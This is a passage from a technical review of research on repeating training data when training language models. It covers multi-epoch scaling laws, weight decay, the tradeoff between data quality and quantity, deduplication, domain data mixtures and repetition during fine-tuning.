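The spacing of repeats matters too. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Changing the order of the portions within an epoch made almost no difference.

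### Larger models or more epochs?

A developer with spare compute but no more text can enlarge the model or train it for more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues advise doing both but increasing epochs slightly faster than model size. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs.

Their law counts repeated tokens as fully new in the Chinchilla data term and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the penalty is P·z, where P is a fitted constant. Under this law, extra epochs can raise the loss, which is impossible under the effective-data formula. The law explained 95% of the variation in loss among their multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

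They also trained the models that each law predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the full version of the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one.

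Lovelace and colleagues attribute the conflicting advice to the Chinchilla constants in the older formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted those constants to C4 results from Hoffmann et al. instead of their own runs. The constants explained only 71% of the variation among their own one-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. Refitting them raised this to 99%. The constant that limits the value of extra parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, effectively removing the limit, and the formula then also favoured larger models.

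This is a strong criticism of the fit, but Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice directly. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommended reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size. That result doesn't depend on the fitted constants, and the run used several hundred times the compute of Lovelace and colleagues' run in the comparison above.

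The choice between more parameters and more epochs may matter less than the dispute suggests. When compute and unique data are fixed, the product of epochs and parameters is also fixed, and z changes only slowly as a developer trades one for the other. In Chai and Xiong's fitted results, ignoring the harm from repetition when choosing a model size raised the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte, up to the point where more compute stopped helping. They recommend increasing parameters and epochs at about the same rate until roughly five or six epochs. The full law of Lovelace and colleagues favours larger models more strongly because its penalty rises faster with epochs (exponent 1.68) than with parameters (1.35).

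### When do repeated tokens lose half their value?

Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after four to five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, with R\* = 15, gives about 25 epochs for the same drop.

Part of the gap comes from uncertainty in R\*. The half-value point falls between five and six epochs with the other value that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, 2.9, and at about 13 epochs with the 7.8 that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their own runs. Chai and Xiong avoided this problem by measuring the value of repeats against actual one-epoch runs, but their models were small and trained without weight decay or dropout.

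Because the loss curve is so shallow, these estimates can show little harm from four epochs and still differ on the value of a repeated token.

A single R\* for all datasets may also be wrong. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that the useful number of epochs grows with the size of the dataset, and finds the same trend in language models. Qin and colleagues (2026) inferred from a fitted law that repeats lose value as tokens per parameter increase, but Chai and Xiong measured the opposite. Chai and Xiong point out that small errors in a fitted law can greatly distort the inferred value of a token. Qin and colleagues also used much stronger weight decay, which may explain part of the difference.

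### Weight decay and varied repeats

Weight decay pulls a model's parameters slightly towards zero at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty P by about 70%. The stronger setting also raised the loss in one-epoch training, so it helps only when compute is plentiful relative to data. With 250 million unique tokens, their law predicts that it starts to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the configuration they predicted would be best with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the standard setting.

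Weight decay does not work in every setup. When Xue and colleagues added it to dropout in their T5 model, training became unstable and failed. But Lovelace and colleagues' results suggest that Chai and Xiong's figures overstate the harm from repetition for models trained with ordinary weight decay.

Another way to limit overfitting is to change how the text appears on each pass. Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens each time, which raised the loss slightly at four epochs but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte at 16. Masked diffusion models vary the task far more because they learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that repeated data remained almost as good as fresh data for these models for up to 100 epochs.

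## Is it better to repeat good data or to add worse data?

Most of the studies so far compared repeated text with new text of the same quality. But developers who filter web data have only worse text left to add, so they must choose between repeating the good text and adding the worse text. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues call this the quality-quantity tradeoff. They found that a strict filter is best for a short training run and a looser one for a long run. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, so their results may not transfer to language models.

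### How good data loses its value

Goyal and colleagues ranked 128 million image-caption pairs from the web by how well each caption fits its image. They split the best 40% into four pools of about 12.8 million pairs each and trained models on each pool separately for 2 to 10 epochs.

For data seen once, they model the error after n samples as a·n^b + d, where d is the lowest possible error. The exponent b measures the utility of the data. It is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls. It was −0.18 for the best pool and −0.10 for the fourth. With repetition, b shrinks towards zero:

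b_j = b · (1/2)^((j−1)/τ)

Here b_j is the exponent during epoch j, and τ is the number of epochs after which it has halved. The error after k epochs is

y_k = a · n₁^b₁ · (n₂/n₁)^b₂ · … · (n_k/n_(k−1))^b_k + d

where n_j is the number of samples seen by the end of epoch j. After four epochs, the best pool had become less useful than the fourth pool was on its first pass.

The formula can also predict how a mixture of pools will perform without training on it. If training alternates between two pools, one sample from each multiplies the error above d by (1 + 1/n)^b₁ · (1 + 1/n)^b₂. This is almost the same as (1 + 2/n) raised to the average of b₁ and b₂, so the mixture's exponent is that average. The half-life τ is multiplied by the number of pools because a CLIP model compares each image with the captions of other images, so twice as many pairs offer four times as many comparisons. Language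 models make no such comparisons, so the scaling of τ is the step least likely to transfer to them.

As an illustration, suppose that a good pool has b = −0.18 and a worse one b = −0.10, and that each has 12.8 million samples and a half-life of 4.7 epochs. The mixture then has b = −0.14 and a half-life of 9.4 epochs. With a = 1, d = 0 and samples counted in units of one pool, the formula gives these errors:

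| Samples seen | Good pool only | Both pools |
|---|---|---|
| 25.6 million | 0.90 (2 epochs) | 0.91 (1 epoch) |
| 51.2 million | 0.82 (4 epochs) | 0.83 (2 epochs) |
| 76.8 million | 0.79 (6 epochs) | 0.79 (3 epochs) |
| 128 million | 0.77 (10 epochs) | 0.75 (5 epochs) |
| 256 million | 0.75 (20 epochs) | 0.70 (10 epochs) |

The good pool leads at first but falls behind after about 70 million samples, though the exact point depends on the units. This comparison treats both runs as having the same error after 12.8 million samples, so it leaves out any lead the good pool gains in its first epoch.

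The constants that Goyal and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, an image classification test, imply that the best training set is the top 10% of the data up to 100 million samples seen (about 8 epochs), the top 20% from there to 350 million (about 14 epochs), and the top 30% beyond that. Their training runs at 32 million and 640 million samples agreed with this order. They also tested the filter used to build LAION, a popular public dataset. The filter keeps about a tenth of the image-text pairs. At 128 million samples, the filtered data beat the unfiltered data by an average of 7.5 percentage points over 18 tasks. The unfiltered data was better beyond 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times.

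The evidence for the order of the filters is stronger than the evidence for the constants. Many combinations of constants fitted the single-pool runs well but predicted the mixtures badly, so the team had to search a grid of possible values. They also don't know whether the constants would stay the same for a pool 100 times larger.

### Does the tradeoff hold for language models?

Muennighoff and colleagues had already tried two filters on a dataset of about 178 billion tokens, training language models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each. The first filter kept the quarter of the data with the lowest perplexity according to a model trained on Wikipedia. This left 44 billion tokens to repeat about twice, and it improved the average score on 19 language tasks. The second filter removed duplicated text, which left 21 billion tokens to repeat four times, and it did not help.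 The first result fits the tradeoff, since repeating data for two epochs does very little harm. But the two filters select different text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of selection from the effect of extra epochs.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested the choice more directly by comparing one epoch of RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, with ten epochs of DCLM-baseline, which is roughly its best tenth. Models trained on the repeated data scored higher at several compute budgets, provided the weight decay was raised. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score on 22 tasks from 0.489 to 0.523. Training for one epoch on new text of the same quality gave 0.550. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay with the square root of the number of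 epochs, which would roughly triple it here, but tripling it gave only 0.513.

This agrees with the CLIP results, in which the LAION-filtered tenth was also well ahead after ten epochs. Fang and colleagues did not compare the best tenth with the best fifth, where the first crossover would be. They also found that the repeated tenth can lose when it has too few unique tokens for the model's size, and they expect it to lose when data is much scarcer than compute.

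Sedova, Seto and colleagues did find a crossover in a language-model experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). They mixed high-quality web text with ordinary web text and varied how much the quality filter kept, from the top 1% (26 million tokens) to the top 20% (982 million). The top 5% gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% overtook it. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. However, they measured loss on the text used to train the quality filter, so the test favours training data similar to that text.

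Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, measured quality by performance on five benchmarks instead. They divided web text into six quality bands and trained two models with 850 million parameters, one of which saw the top 5% about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The two were similar early on, but the model with more repetition finished with a higher loss. To predict such results, the team add up the "information" that a model gains from each band:

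information = Σ f · M · log K · (1 − exp(−λR / log K))

For each band, M is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes and f is the value of a token, which is higher for better bands. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ depends on the size of the model. More passes over a band never reduce its information, so repetition does harm only by taking the place of other text. The law predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the best recipe found with the law takes half of the tokens from the top 5% and nearly all the rest from the next 15%, which is about ten passes over the first band and three over the second.

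### Does removing duplicates help?

Deduplication is a filter too, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence that occurred more than 61,000 times in C4. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for about two epochs on C4, with and without its duplicates. When generating text without a prompt, models trained with the duplicates produced 1.6% to 1.9% of their tokens in long passages copied from the training data, compared with less than 0.3% for models trained without them. Deduplication did not worsen perplexity on new text and sometimes improved it. One form of deduplication lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points. For comparison, the results of smaller models varied by about 1 point from run to run.

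Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, found no clear benefit from deduplication. They trained models of eight sizes, up to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a curated collection of English text, and a second set on a deduplicated copy. Every model processed about 300 billion tokens, but the deduplicated copy had only 207 billion, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. The two sets scored similarly on common benchmarks, and the partial second epoch did no visible harm.

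The studies differ in several ways:

- **Measure:** Lee and colleagues measured perplexity and copying but ran no benchmarks, while Biderman and colleagues compared benchmark scores.
- **Data:** Many duplicates in C4 are computer-generated pages that differ only in a name or a date. The creators of the Pile repeated some good sources on purpose, so deduplication also removes copies that may have been useful.
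- **Replacement:** In the Pythia experiment, a partial second epoch took the place of the duplicates, so both sets of models trained on repeated text.

Deduplication reduces copying of training text more consistently than it improves scores. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Pythia models memorised slightly less of their training data when it was deduplicated. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) recommends deduplicating the training data of any model in public use, even if this does not improve the model's scores, because it reduces leaks of training text.

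The filter that failed for Muennighoff and colleagues was also much harsher than the exact-match method of Lee and colleagues. The filter removed every sample that shared 100 characters with another, leaving only 12% of the tokens. The exact-match method removed only repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, about 7% of C4.

Fang and colleagues found another reason why deduplication can fail. They selected 138 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline in four ways and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each selection:

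| Selection | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Duplicates removed, then random documents | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Each group of duplicates kept or dropped as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

In this filtered corpus, documents with many copies tend to be better, although training on all the copies is harmful. A small random sample is more likely to include these documents than others, but it contains few copies of each. Removing the duplicates first loses this advantage because it gives every document the same chance of selection. When less text was available, the best approach was to set the number of copies by quality, with up to five for the best documents. It scored 41.2, against 40.4 for treating the selected documents equally.

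### How often can a scarce source be repeated in a mixture?

Developers often have a small amount of text in a particular language or field and plenty of general web text. Sedova and colleagues studied this case with more than 2,000 training runs on models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unrepeated English web text. Loss on German was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 repeats of the German text. They attribute this tolerance for repetition to the steady supply of new English text, which limits overfitting.

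This result is compatible with the damage that Hernandez et al. found from a repeated subset. In that study, the repeated text was a random sample of the same corpus, so it offered nothing that the remaining text lacked. Here, the scarce text is the only source of German, and the loss on German does not measure any harm to performance on English.

Their law applies the effective-data formula only to the scarce text:

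L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh, where D_eff = (1 − h)·D + w·D_T

D is the total number of training tokens, h is the share given to the scarce text, D_T is the effective amount of that text, and w is its value relative to general text. The term γh penalizes giving the scarce text a large share. On later stages of the German runs, the law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 72% for a version of Goyal and colleagues' formula. The practical difference was smaller, since choosing the mixture with the new law wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, compared with 31% for the older formula. A law that ignored repetition wasted 88%.

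Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found much lower limits on repetition. They mixed web text with one specialised source at a time and repeated that source one to seven times. The source's unique tokens made up 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens. Loss on the source was lowest after 5 to 6 passes for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text.

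The short range of repeats does not explain why the two studies differ, since the loss in Li and colleagues' runs was already rising before seven passes. The teams used different text, optimisers and training lengths, and neither tested which of these matters. Li and colleagues did find that the loss began to rise after fewer passes when the learning rate started to fall earlier in training.

The two studies also found different effects of model size on the best number of repeats. Sedova and colleagues kept the amount of scarce text fixed and found that the best number fell as models grew, although larger models still reached a lower loss. Li and colleagues increased the scarce text in proportion to model size and found that the best number rose slightly. Both results are consistent with Chai and Xiong's finding that a larger model tolerates fewer epochs unless its unique data grows too.

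The findings conflict more clearly on which text is safest to repeat. Li and colleagues found that sources with lower loss tolerated more passes (a correlation of −0.94), but they tested only four sources. Chai and Xiong found that predictable text, such as code, overfits soonest. They did not use mixtures or rank sources by loss, and either difference could help explain the conflict.

### Fine-tuning on a few reasoning examples

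In fine-tuning, repeating a small dataset many times can work better than adding new data of the same kind. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on step-by-step solutions written by another model. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of examples. Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 17% on three mathematics and science tests after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples.

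Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. The one-pass model reached the end of its answer in 24% of attempts, compared with 89% for the 32-epoch model, and an unfinished attempt scores nothing. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the models were learning how to set out a long solution more than they were learning new facts. The gains stopped once a model had memorised its examples. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the average score peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

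These results do not carry over directly to pretraining. The models already had broad knowledge from pretraining and needed to learn a narrow behaviour, whereas pretraining has to supply that knowledge. Success in pretraining studies is also usually measured by held-out loss, which rose in these runs while test scores improved, so by that measure the repetition would have counted as harmful.
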